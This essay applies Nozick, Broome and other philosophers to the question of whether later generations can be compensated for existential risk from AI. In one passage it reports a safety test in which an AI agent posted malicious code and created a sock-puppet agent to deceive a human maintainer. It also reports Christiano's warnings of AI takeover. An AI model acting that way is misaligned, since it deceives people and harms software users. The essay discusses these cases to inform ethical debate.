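# Compensating future people for AI risk through bequests and safety research

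## Future people, AI risk and what might be left to them in return

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Part of that risk falls on people who are not yet born, who cannot agree to it or impose a similar risk in return. Earlier decisions have also burdened later generations, through nuclear waste, used-up oil and a warmer climate, and people have proposed leaving a bequest in return, meaning something that one generation deliberately leaves to later people. Whether a bequest could make the risk from AI fair is a question in the philosophy of rights, economics and population ethics.

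*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), begins with a passenger riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead has started to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger says no, as any sane person would. Häggström compares this with the decision Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 over whether to release the model GPT-5. He finds three differences. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. The stakes are also far larger on both sides, since a useful AI does much more good than saving five minutes and a rogue one might kill eight billion people. Finally, the driver asked his passenger, whereas Altman had asked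 few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

Häggström thinks that all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. His conclusion about the stakes is too hasty. Five minutes is a trivial benefit, which is a large part of the reason for the refusal. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, a 1% risk might seem worth taking. Defenders of AI development think the world is in a similar position, and their argument depends on the size of the benefit. The driver also looks better than he might because he would die in the same crash, whereas a developer who leaves a dangerous system behind may have died of old age before it harms anyone.

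### Asking permission

Doctors must explain the risks of a treatment and get the patient's agreement. Häggström considers whether this rule of informed consent could cover AI, which would mean asking eight billion people, and concludes that it could not. If every affected person had a veto, no large project would ever go ahead, including the ones that made the world rich. Without a veto, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it, and the ethicist Sven Ove Hansson thinks it wrong to call this informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström would accept collective consent instead, given through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it, but no such election has taken place.

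Developers are pressing on despite knowing the risks. Häggström suggests that their reasons are a mixture of commercial pressure, confidence that they can handle the problem, the thought that someone else will build the technology anyway, and each company's belief that it had better get there before its rivals. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with the goals people intend for it. The decisions are also largely made by people other than those who bear the risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds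 of AI risk. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with these risks, and judged AI's users and the general public most vulnerable.

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answers the complaint about permission by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, cars or the internet. This is a fair point about upheaval, since inventors have always upset other people's lives without a vote. But it does little to answer a complaint about extinction, because no printer thought his press had a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody.

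People who are not yet born cannot vote on AI risk, and a trustee who voted on their behalf would be guessing. Häggström deliberately leaves them out of his argument, though he shows how longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, would count them. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but the figure rises to ten billion if one counts the 10<sup>16</sup> people who might yet live on Earth, an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Häggström distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, and he calls the far future an impractical detour when AI may, by 2030, kill people who are alive now. Counting only the living is enough for his purpose, which is to show that the companies are acting wrongly. Fairness between generations is a separate matter, because the living might use votes, courts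 and markets to resist the risk or get something for it, while later people have only what others choose to leave them. Payment is the usual substitute when consent is impossible to get, and the philosopher Robert Nozick allowed that it can sometimes take the place of permission.

### The present case for concern

Warnings grew sharper in 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human ratings who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in control, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board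 member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his nearer-term estimate. He worries that training rewards a model for getting high scores from people, which is not the same as wanting what they want. His example, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then set up a second agent to pose as a user and win over the human maintainer.

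Experts as a group give lower estimates, though still worrying ones. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in May and June 2026, gives their forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. A takeover and a mass death are different events, so these forecasts contradict Christiano's less than they seem to, but the gap is still very wide. The moral question doesn't depend on closing that gap, because a 1% risk was enough for the passenger to refuse the jump.

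### Naming a price

In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. He says his own might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this for a forecast. Aaronson corrects them in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, and then gives a forecast that happens to be about the same. He puts the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at roughly 2%, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at a similar or higher level. Häggström conflates the two posts and treats the 2% as the level of extinction risk below which Aaronson sees no good enough reason to halt AI.

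A Faust parameter is the risk of catastrophe that a person would accept in return for knowledge. One difficulty in basing policy on it is that it reflects only one person's judgment. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk to his own life, but someone who would accept no more than one in a million is exposed to the same risk. Häggström raises another difficulty. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable again for GPT-6, and for each rival's next model. If every release carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth. Each release looks tolerable to the people who decide on it, but nobody has agreed to the combined risk.

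### What counts as compensation

To compensate people is to give them something to make up for harming them or exposing them to harm. Full compensation leaves them, by their own preferences, as well off as if the act had never happened. Mitigation is different because it lowers the probability or severity of the harm. A developer who makes a model less likely to kill anyone has mitigated the risk, but has not compensated people for the risk that remains. An apology may matter a great deal to the victim, but it doesn't restore what the victim has lost. A benefit the giver already owed doesn't count as compensation either. If a man owes his neighbour a hundred pounds and then breaks her window, he cannot settle both matters with the same hundred pounds. This makes it hard to treat the ordinary inheritance of later generations as compensation for AI risk, because most of it (roads, laws, science)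 would have come to them without the risk, and some of it was arguably their due.

A payer can also choose when to pay. Payment before the outcome (*ex ante*) goes to everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not harm follows. Payment after the outcome (*ex post*) goes only to the people harmed. Suppose the taxi driver offers each passenger a thousand pounds. If he pays before the jump, all three are richer, but in the one case in a hundred where the car crashes, they die before they can spend the money. If he promises to pay only after a crash, no one is ever paid, because the crash kills him and all the passengers.

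In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Compensation after the fact may therefore fail even in disasters far less severe than extinction. Unlike future people, investors could read the warning before they bought shares.

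### Whom the risk concerns

The catastrophe's effect on people determines when a payment can reach them. Those it kills, whether they are alive today or born later, can benefit only beforehand, through a better life until they die. Others survive in a worse world. Christiano had them in mind when he said, in a lecture that Wells quotes, that a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" even if nobody died. Survivors could receive a payment afterwards if it outlasts the catastrophe and whoever is then in control lets them keep it.

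Some people may never exist because their would-be ancestors die or have fewer children. Carl Shulman and Thornley observe in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that many people reject the idea that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They base their own case for prevention on the living, billions of whom might die. Whether or not their absence is a great loss, people who never exist cannot be paid. Even later people who do exist may owe their existence to the risky choice, which makes it hard to say that the choice harmed them (the non-identity problem).

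The published estimates do not sort people in this way. An event can meet the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's threshold even if nearly nine in ten people survive. Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least five billion people. A permanent loss of human control would be existential even if it killed no one. A single percentage for "AI risk" is therefore not enough to work out how many of the victims anyone could pay.

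Which group future people fall into depends on when a catastrophe happens. On the panel's figures for rapid progress, taken at face value, about half of this century's risk falls after 2050, and many of the people a catastrophe would kill then have not yet been born. If Christiano is right that much of the danger lies within three years, hardly any future people would be among the dead. They would grow up in a worse world or, after an extinction, never exist. So a bequest, however large, can do least for them if extinction comes early.

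### What might be left, and whether it could be enough

The most familiar bequest is capital, such as savings, machines and buildings, which later people can use or sell. Knowledge, such as medicine and engineering, can be used by one person without leaving less for the next, and AI may add a great deal to it. Institutions, from courts to treaties, let later people govern themselves and keep what they have inherited. Safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on catching them when they do not. Because it lowers the risk itself, it may be mitigation rather than compensation.

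Some hold that a good enough bequest makes the risk a fair exchange. They argue that everyone has lived with risks other people chose, and every generation has inherited dangers along with wealth, so later people can reasonably ask only for a package of benefits and risks that they would have accepted. On this view, if AI brings them longer lives, more knowledge and protection against other disasters, at a small enough risk, they would have accepted it, and a generation that refused on their behalf would deprive them of those benefits.

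The opposing view is that such a payment cannot reach the people who need compensation. If the gamble succeeds, the bequest goes to people who were not harmed. If it fails, the dead cannot use the bequest, and people who were never born cannot receive it. On this view, a larger bequest would not help.

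## Nozick's broken arm: when paying the victim is enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974, p. 66) imagines a man who hears that somebody slipped in front of a house, broke an arm, sued and collected $2,000. The man thinks the person was lucky, since the money completely covers the injury. Then a stranger warns the man that he may break his arm sometime in the coming month, and promises him $2,000 if he does. Nozick expects the man to spend the month jumping at noises behind him.

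In the taxi case, payment was useless because everyone died in the crash. Here the victim survives and receives the money after their arm is broken. If payment can ever make it acceptable to harm people without asking them, it should do so here.

Nozick's book defends a minimal state, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a greater total good. Nozick calls an act a boundary crossing if it intrudes on something a person has a right to, such as his body or his property. The two central questions of chapter 4 are why any such act should be forbidden if the victim is compensated, and why any should be allowed if the victim has not agreed to it (p. 59).

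### Full compensation and the price of a bargain

Nozick's standard is full compensation, measured by the losses a reasonably prudent victim would suffer (p. 58). A man who neglects his broken arm until it sets crooked therefore cannot claim compensation for the crookedness.

Full compensation may still be unfair to the victim. Suppose the stranger would pay up to $5,000 for the right to break the arm, and the man would accept no less than $2,000. Any price in between would leave both of them better off. Under a rule of full compensation, the stranger pays only $2,000 and keeps the whole $3,000 gain. Nozick calls this division unfair and arbitrary (p. 64). Market compensation is the price the two would have reached by bargaining beforehand, which is usually higher.

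A bequest that only just made up for the risk from AI would have the same fault. The present generation would keep all the gains from the technology, and later people would be no better off. If they could have bargained, they would surely have insisted on a share. Nobody can say how large a share, because in Nozick's view the best way to discover a market price is to let the bargaining happen (p. 65).

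### Fear and the other objections to paying afterwards

Nozick thinks the arm-breaker's offer is unacceptable mainly because of the fear it causes. The $2,000 compensates the victim for the broken arm, and a larger sum might also cover his month of fear. But a neighbour who spent the same month afraid and was never attacked gets nothing. Where the law lets anyone break arms for a fee, no single attacker causes the general fear, so there is nobody to charge for it. Nozick thinks this gives the public a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts outright. By contrast, he would not spend a month afraid if he knew that someone might take his car and compensate him fully (pp. 66–67).

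An attacker might try to get around this by announcing his plans and paying everyone the announcement frightened. Nozick replies that almost nobody could afford it, and that people would still worry about announcements they had not heard (p. 68).

Nozick admits that his explanation may not go very deep. He finds it puzzling that people would fear a package they think good on the whole, yet they do seem to fear a broken arm even with $500 on top of full compensation. If people who grew up amid random violence learned to live with it, their calm would remove the reason for the ban (pp. 69–71). This is a serious weakness when the explanation is applied to later generations. Unborn people fear nothing when the decision is made, and they may grow up so used to dangerous AI that they hardly think about it. It would be odd if that made the risk easier to justify. A child who has never worried about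 a bomb under the house has as much reason to object to it as an anxious one.

Nozick's other reasons, given briefly on page 71, do not depend on anyone's state of mind, so they carry over better. Letting people cross others' boundaries and pay later uses those others as means to someone else's ends and leaves their plans open to arbitrary disruption. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and a rule that allows injuries only with full compensation would in effect forbid those (pp. 65–66). The person who crosses a boundary may also be unable to pay.

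Nozick is undecided about whether to forbid risky acts by people who lack the money or insurance to cover the harm (p. 78). Forbidding them all would restrict many people who will never hurt anybody, but allowing them leaves others to bear any uncompensated losses. An ordinary uninsured driver can at least hope that the damage will be small, but Anthropic cannot, because it has warned its investors about losses that insurers might be unable to cover.

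### Acts to which nobody could have agreed

Despite these objections, Nozick does not forbid every crossing without consent. Sometimes the obstacle to an agreement is something other than the victim's refusal (pp. 71–72). The person may be temporarily out of reach, or it may be clear that an act will hurt somebody but not whom. Or he may be in a monastery for six months under a vow of silence, so that asking him is possible but very expensive. Forbidding the act in all such cases would mean giving up benefits that may be large.

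So Nozick concludes that one may cross a person's boundary and pay compensation afterwards only if prior consent was impossible or very costly to get. He adds that this condition is not sufficient. The act must also not spread fear, and its benefits must be great, though he has no mechanism for deciding when they are great enough. He concedes that he has not found a precise principle (p. 73).

Future people meet Nozick's condition about consent better than anyone in his examples. The monk will come out in six months, but no amount of money would let developers talk to someone who will be born in 2090. Pausing development for thirty years would not solve the problem, because people born this year could then have their say but another generation would still be unborn.

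However, Nozick's concession also relies on what happens afterwards. When the monk comes out, the person who crossed his boundary can find him, pay him and argue with him over the amount. With AI, the developer may die before the victim is born, and the victim may die before anyone can pay. Nozick's efficiency argument compares the cost of getting agreement beforehand with the cost of compensating afterwards, so it gives no reason to go ahead if compensation is impossible. The exemption also covers only the unborn. Developers could ask living people, at some expense, and if they refused, the fact that later generations can't be asked would not cancel their refusal.

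A footnote to the chapter, on natural resources, does mention future people (p. 81). If they will one day pay to walk through unspoiled forest, somebody can profit by owning the forest now and preserving it. Private ownership therefore gives later people some influence over forests today, but none over AI, because nobody can buy their safety now and sell it to them later.

### Three rules for a risky act

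Most harmful acts carry only a chance of harm, and Nozick finds it hard to say how small a chance is small enough. One could multiply the probability by the size of the harm and forbid everything above some figure. But in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, so the tradition has no minimum harm from which to take the figure (pp. 74–75). He is left with three possible rules (pp. 75–76):

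1. Forbid the act and punish it, even if nobody is hurt or the victims receive compensation.
2. Allow it, provided that the agent compensates the people actually harmed.
3. Allow it, provided that the agent compensates everybody exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Suppose a factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken arm, for which $2,000 would be full compensation. Under prohibition, the factory stops, no arms break and nobody is paid. If the owner has to pay only the injured, he pays for one arm on average, with a 37% chance that nobody is hurt, a 37% chance that one person is, and a 26% chance that two or more are. Neighbours who escape injury get nothing for having run the risk. If he has to pay everyone exposed, each neighbour receives $2, or somewhat more if they dislike gambling or are frightened. At $2 each, he pays $2,000 however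 many arms break, and anyone who is injured receives only $2.

Nozick points out that the neighbours can fix this by pooling their payments and giving the money to whoever is hurt (p. 76). The pool works because arms break separately. Suppose instead that the danger is a single explosion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, that would break all 1,000 arms at once. Each neighbour faces the same risk as before and receives the same $2. But if the explosion happens, the injuries call for $2 million in compensation, the pool still holds $2,000, and each neighbour gets back only his own $2. An insurer with customers in other towns could make up the difference. A global catastrophe caused by AI would resemble the explosion, but there would be no unaffected towns to draw on.

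Protection can be part of a payment. Nozick imagines airlines that pay to soundproof the houses around an airport and then pay the owners for any remaining loss in the houses' value (p. 80). Soundproofing is strictly mitigation, but he counts its cost towards what the airlines owe, and an AI developer might claim the same credit for safety work.

### When the harm is death

Nozick leaves open whether a payment can cancel the wrong of risking someone's death, though the chapter can easily give the impression that he thinks none can. He writes that risks of death present the hardest issues, and that *if* death cannot be compensated for, the next best alternative *might* be to pay everybody exposed to the risk (p. 77). This is compatible with his remark that a rule of payment in effect forbids injuries beyond compensation, because that remark is about inflicting an injury rather than risking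 one. He does not claim that paying everyone exposed would put everything right.

Payment after a death can be of some use to the victim too. Suppose the factory's neighbours face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death instead of a broken arm, and the owner must pay $1 million to the estate of anyone he kills. (The philosopher John Broome has argued that no finite sum would be enough.) A dead neighbour cannot spend the money, but while he is alive he can sell the right to it to a company that buys many such rights. The right is worth at most its expected value of $1,000, and competition among buyers would push the price towards that, so each neighbour could have nearly $1,000 to spend now. Nozick admits that this would not fully compensate anyone who died, and that people who came to no harm would also profit, but he thinks each person might find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory beforehand (p.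 77).

The market for these rights works only if people survive to pay and collect. A right to $1 million on condition that everyone on Earth is dead would sell for nothing, because the buyer would be dead too. Paying people in advance for their exposure to the risk is therefore the only way left to compensate them for extinction. At $1 million a life, compensating eight billion people for a 1% risk would cost $80 trillion, which is more than any company has, even without counting the unborn.

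Later generations would have to receive an advance payment after they are born and before the catastrophe. Someone born in 2040 and killed in 2060 would have twenty years to benefit from a bequest, so Nozick's next best alternative makes sense for that person. But the payers would have to set the money aside long before they knew who would receive it.

### Fried's risk pool and the children

Compensating everyone for every risk would require an enormous number of tiny transactions. Nozick considers an arrangement from the legal philosopher Charles Fried that would avoid them. Fried suggests that people would rather live under a system that lets everyone impose "normal" risks of death on one another than under one that forbids all such risks. A driver endangers pedestrians and, when he walks, accepts the same danger from other drivers. No money changes hands, because the freedom to impose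 risks on others compensates each person for the risks he bears (p. 76).

Nozick thinks separate payments would be fairer than the pool, which he says treats children who die from one of these risks worst. Such a child has had no benefit comparable to that of the adults who imposed the risk. He adds that it does not help much that every adult once ran the same risks as a child, or that children who survive will one day impose them on other children (p. 77).

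People who are not yet born are in the position of these children, and in some ways a worse one. The risk from AI runs only one way, since nothing they do can endanger the people who built it. Nozick's reply about the children also answers a defender who might say that every generation endangers the next, so that those who inherit this danger may create dangers of their own. Someone killed by a catastrophe at twenty gains nothing from a freedom to endanger others that he never lived to use, and if the catastrophe is extinction, there is no next generation to pass the risk to. It would also be a stretch to call a risk of extinction "normal" in the way driving is.

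Reciprocity plays a larger part in Rabinowitz's doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978), which attacks Nozick's whole treatment of risk. Rabinowitz complains that Nozick treats each risky act as an isolated case of one person endangering another, when in ordinary life everybody both creates risks and bears them. He would have public rules settle who may do what, and choose the people who write them by something like democratic means. His criticism is a good one for drivers and pedestrians, but it has less force for future people, because they can't put us at risk in return.

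### Paying the people who must stop

Nozick's "Principle of Compensation" covers people who are forbidden to take risks, not the victims of those risks. His example is an epileptic who may not drive (pp. 78–79). The epileptic might never have hurt anybody, and without a car he must pay for taxis or a chauffeur, so those who are safer because he stays off the road must compensate him for the disadvantage. Nozick does not extend the rule to everyone whom a ban inconveniences. He thinks you need not pay a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on you, and a factory's neighbours need not pay its owner for the profit he loses when they stop him using a very dangerous process (p. 79).

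On Nozick's account, governments that halted the development of advanced AI would probably owe the developers little. Compensation depends on whether a ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation, not on whether it leaves him worse off than he would have been. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has others is not disadvantaged in this sense (pp. 82–83), and an AI company that could sell safer products is in much the same position. The company might object that it was only earning a living, as everybody does. Nozick anticipates this objection, since almost any act counts as ordinary if described loosely enough, and he allows that someone whose *only* possible livelihood is the dangerous one perhaps deserves compensation (p. 82). Few AI engineers are in that position. A closer match to Nozick's epileptic would be a worker whom the law barred from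 using AI while his competitors went on using it. A firm that drew up plans for a dangerous model only so that others would pay it to drop them would deserve nothing, for the same reason that a blackmailer may not charge whatever his victim will pay for silence (pp. 84–86).

The principle also provides a test of whether a ban is worthwhile. If the people who gain security value it less than the ban costs those it disadvantages, they will not pay, and the ban will rightly lapse (p. 83). But much of the security from a halt to AI would go to people who are not yet born and cannot contribute, so a test that counts only what the living will pay would let some worthwhile bans fail.

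### Can payment repair a wrong, or license one?

The discussion so far has assumed full compensation as the standard. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, doubts that it settles the moral question even where payment is easy. She finds two ideas in Nozick's definition. One is that the victim ends up no worse off. But then a rich man could do as he liked to a desperately poor woman, provided he fed and housed her afterwards, and poorer future people would be cheaper to endanger. The other is that the victim would not mind, because he is indifferent between an unbroken arm and a broken one with $2,000. Hayenhjelm denies that this indifference shows he would have agreed. She compares him to a voter who has read only one candidate's programme and may prefer that candidate, which does not entitle anyone else to cast her vote.

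Hayenhjelm adds an objection from the philosopher Peter Railton, that compensation of this kind becomes a mere price for doing what one wants. The Bullingdon Club, a student dining society, was known for wrecking restaurants after its annual dinners and paying generously for the damage. Hayenhjelm contrasts the club with a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers its owner a whole collection of seashells. The shells do not cover the loss, but they do more to put things right than the club's money, because the child is sorry and does not mean to do it again. She calls this apologetic compensation and argues that it can right a wrong without a separate apology. But it can only come afterwards, because nobody can sincerely regret an act they are about to commit. A payment in advance may therefore tempt people to accept a risk, but it cannot justify imposing the risk on those who refuse.

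Nozick can reply that he is not trying to repair a wrong. If an act is permissible on condition of payment, a person who pays has done nothing to apologise for, and an airline that soundproofs the houses under its flight path has not insulted the people in them. I think this answers the point about regret, but not the question of who decides whether the payment is enough. Hayenhjelm is right that the person who wants to break the arm should not be the judge. Her objection is weaker for the unborn to the extent that, unlike the living, they cannot answer for themselves, so an estimate of their preferences does not override a decision they have made. But an AI developer would still be a poor choice to make the estimate.

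On Hayenhjelm's account, people who meant a bequest as an apology would also have to acknowledge what they had done and stop doing it. A generation that pays into a fund for posterity while releasing ever riskier models is behaving like the dining club. An institution that outlived the developers might do better by compensating survivors of a catastrophe, since Hayenhjelm allows a government to compensate people for its predecessors' policies, such as forced sterilisation.

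She allows compensation one further use, sharing burdens fairly. If everyone has agreed that nuclear power is worth its risks, the people who live beside the plant can still claim extra compensation. This assumes that everyone has accepted the activity, but no later generation has accepted AI.

### Would a right against risk forbid everything?

Hayenhjelm's argument is about people who have a right not to be put at risk. Some philosophers doubt that there can be such a right, because almost everything anyone does endangers somebody. Making toast, for example, carries a tiny chance of a fire that kills the neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against every risk, nobody may make toast or do almost anything else. If this objection, known as the paralysis objection, succeeds, later generations have no right against the risk from AI, and the present one owes them nothing on that basis.

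Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two replies to the paralysis objection. The first is that only risks above some threshold violate rights. The second is that good reasons can justify overriding a right, but whoever overrides it must compensate its holder. He finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies and why.

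Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* shows why it is hard to defend a probability threshold below which imposing a risk violates nobody's rights. In one example, a man picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires once at a sleeping stranger's head. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, below many thresholds one might choose, yet anybody would be entitled to stop him. In another, someone can dump poison either in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming the one neighbour who uses it, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between those two probabilities, dumping the poison in the river violates nobody's rights, even though the chance that it harms someone is about 63%. An AI company could similarly expose billions of people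 to a risk that is small for each of them.

Nozick's explanation is that mining and railways are valuable enough to permit and Russian roulette is not (p. 74). Smith replies that the game would be no better in a society that prized it. He proposes instead to change what counts as a high risk. If a toaster kills a neighbour, the death needs a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. A death in Russian roulette doesn't, because the revolver was loaded. For Smith a risk is high, in the sense that matters for rights, when the harm would be a normal outcome of the act, however improbable it is. The neighbour therefore has a right not to be subjected to Russian roulette, but no right that others not make toast.

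On this account, whether AI development violates rights depends less on whether the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 10% than on how well anyone understands the systems. If a takeover would require a freak combination of failures, building AI is like making toast. If developers have no plan for controlling a superintelligence, as Hubinger said of his own company, a loss of control would need little explanation, and releasing one looks more like picking up a revolver. Smith's view has an awkward consequence. If a high fence kept people away from the river, so that any poisoning would need a special explanation, he would count the river as the better choice even if the chance that somebody is harmed remained 63%, which few people would accept. He also gives only a tentative reason why rights should depend on what is normal, which is that an agent is not fully responsible for harm that comes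 about through outside interference.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, answers the paralysis objection by giving the people who take risks some rights as well. Some risks are generally permissible because banning them would restrict people's freedom disproportionately. These include risks of slight harm, risks of damage that the agent can compensate almost completely, and risks the agent can control with proper care, such as those of driving. A woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can afford a new copy, but not if it is a signed first edition. Steigleder thinks nearly full compensation is realistic only for property, and even then not for keepsakes or works of art. All other risks are generally impermissible, including any with the potential for catastrophe, even if they appear controllable. This scheme permits making toast and ordinary driving, but advanced AI needs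 a special justification.

Steigleder accepts three justifications for imposing a risk. The first is consent, which unborn people cannot give. The second is an emergency in which more important rights take priority over less important ones, but he does not let this excuse a practice that endangers people permanently. The third is that the risk is an unavoidable part of a practice that protects people from greater dangers, as he thinks a market economy does. Defenders of AI would choose the third, arguing that AI will cure diseases and guard against other disasters. They would have to show that there is no safer way to get that protection, and that everyone exposed, including people born later, is better protected with AI than without it. Steigleder also requires the community to insure the people who bear the risk, which no community could do after extinction.

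## Broome's public project: what payment can offset a risk of death

Nozick left open whether any payment can make up for putting someone's life at risk. Governments have to decide, because building tunnels, dams and railways kills people. Suppose a government plans a long tunnel and knows from experience that one of the 10,000 people who work on it will die. If it knew who, no sum would persuade that person to take the job. Because it doesn't know, it can offer every worker $1,000 to run a 1 in 10,000 risk, and they may well accept. One worker dies in either case, so Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argued that not knowing who will die cannot make such a project acceptable.

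### The compensation test

Broome criticizes a common form of cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's gains and losses in money. Under the compensation test, an analyst finds the smallest sum each loser would consider full compensation and the largest sum each gainer would pay for the benefit. If a road takes a field that a farmer values at $50,000 and saves drivers time worth $80,000 to them, the drivers can pay the farmer and still be $30,000 better off. Broome accepts this reasoning only if the drivers actually pay.

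Compensation becomes a problem when the road kills somebody. To keep the argument simple, Broome considers a victim who dies at once and cannot leave money to anyone. No finite sum could compensate her, because money is no use to her once she is dead. Her loss therefore counts as infinite, and an analyst would have to reject any project that was bound to kill one person, even if it spared millions of people great suffering. Broome thinks this conclusion must be wrong.

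The economist E. J. Mishan had noticed the difficulty in 1969, and his way around it became standard. Projects seldom kill people who can be identified in advance, so Mishan priced the added risk to each person instead of the death.

### How a small risk gets a price

Economists use such payments to calculate the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people accept for a small added risk of death, divided by that risk. For the tunnel, $1,000 divided by 1/10,000 gives $10 million. That is also the total paid to the 10,000 workers, one of whom dies, though no worker has offered to die for that sum. According to Greaves (2014), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, economists infer these values from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, or from surveys that ask people how much they would pay or accept.

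The figure is reliable only for risks about as small as the one it came from. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, use a simple model to explain why. A person has wealth *w*, a probability *p* of surviving, and no use for money after death. If a project raises her risk of dying by *x*, a payment *C* leaves her exactly as well off as before when

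(*p* − *x*)(*w* + *C*) = *pw*, so that *C* = *xw*/(*p* − *x*).

The payment has to rise faster than the risk because the person can spend it only if she survives. Someone with $10 million who would otherwise be certain to live is richer than most tunnel workers, but she too would need about $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.

| Added risk of death | Price at $10 million per statistical life | Price in the model |
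|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $90 million |
| 99% | $9.9 million | $990 million |
| Certain death | $10 million | No finite sum |

The gap at 10% looks small only because the model values every extra dollar equally, however rich she becomes. For most people, extra money matters less as they get richer, and there may be a limit to how much it can improve a life. Suppose a woman's present life is 95% as good for her as the best life money could buy, and that death counts as zero. If she accepts a 10% risk of death, any payment gives her at most a 90% chance of that best life, which is worse than her present life. She will refuse any sum for a risk above 5%, although she might accept a 1 in 10,000 risk for $1,000. No payment would persuade her to accept a risk as large as the one Hubinger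 sees in AI, more than 10% within a decade.

Some models put a finite price on certain death because the people in them care about what their heirs receive. In *Life and Death Choices*, a chapter of the textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory*, a worker earns about $25,000 a year and values his life at $1 million when the risk is small. He would need $11 million added to his estate to be indifferent between living and dying. In *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, Feldman (1997) gets $67.5 million for a man who values his life at $5 million when the risk is small. Broome left heirs out for simplicity, but that assumption is realistic for extinction, which would leave no heirs.

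### What the victim does not know

Broome argues against Mishan mostly through examples. In one, a government is considering closing the only clinic that treats a rare disease. The disease is fatal without treatment, only a government laboratory can diagnose it, and the latest results are due tomorrow. Today everyone faces a small risk, and the government can compensate them for it cheaply. Once the results arrive, the patients will know who they are and no sum will satisfy them, so the closure passes the compensation test if the government decides today but not if it waits. The closure would also pass if the names were already in a sealed box that nobody had opened, or if the government had read them and kept quiet. Broome calls this playing a trick on people's ignorance.

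In another of his cases, a government must choose between a project that will kill one named person and one that will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet name. Under Mishan's method, it should choose the second project. Broome also supposes that people ignore a one in ten million chance of death and ask nothing for it. A country of fifty million could then kill five citizens at random and count their deaths as having no cost.

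Mishan's defence was that each person is the best judge of his own interest, so an economist has to accept whatever price people put on a risk. Broome answers that a person who knows only his probability of dying is still ignorant of whether he will die. It is in the interest of the worker who will die to refuse every offer, but he doesn't know that he is the one. The government doesn't know who will die either, but it knows that somebody will and that no sum would be enough for him. For Broome, the valuation that counts is the one made after a project's effects are settled, because an earlier one measures only the expectations the project creates.

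In the textbook's version of the problem, a project costs $20 million, brings benefits of $50 million and will kill five workers. Valuing each statistical life at $1 million gives the project a net benefit of $25 million. If the victims are identified as Adam, Ben, Charles, Dave and Edward, and each would want $11 million in compensation, the project has a net loss of $25 million.

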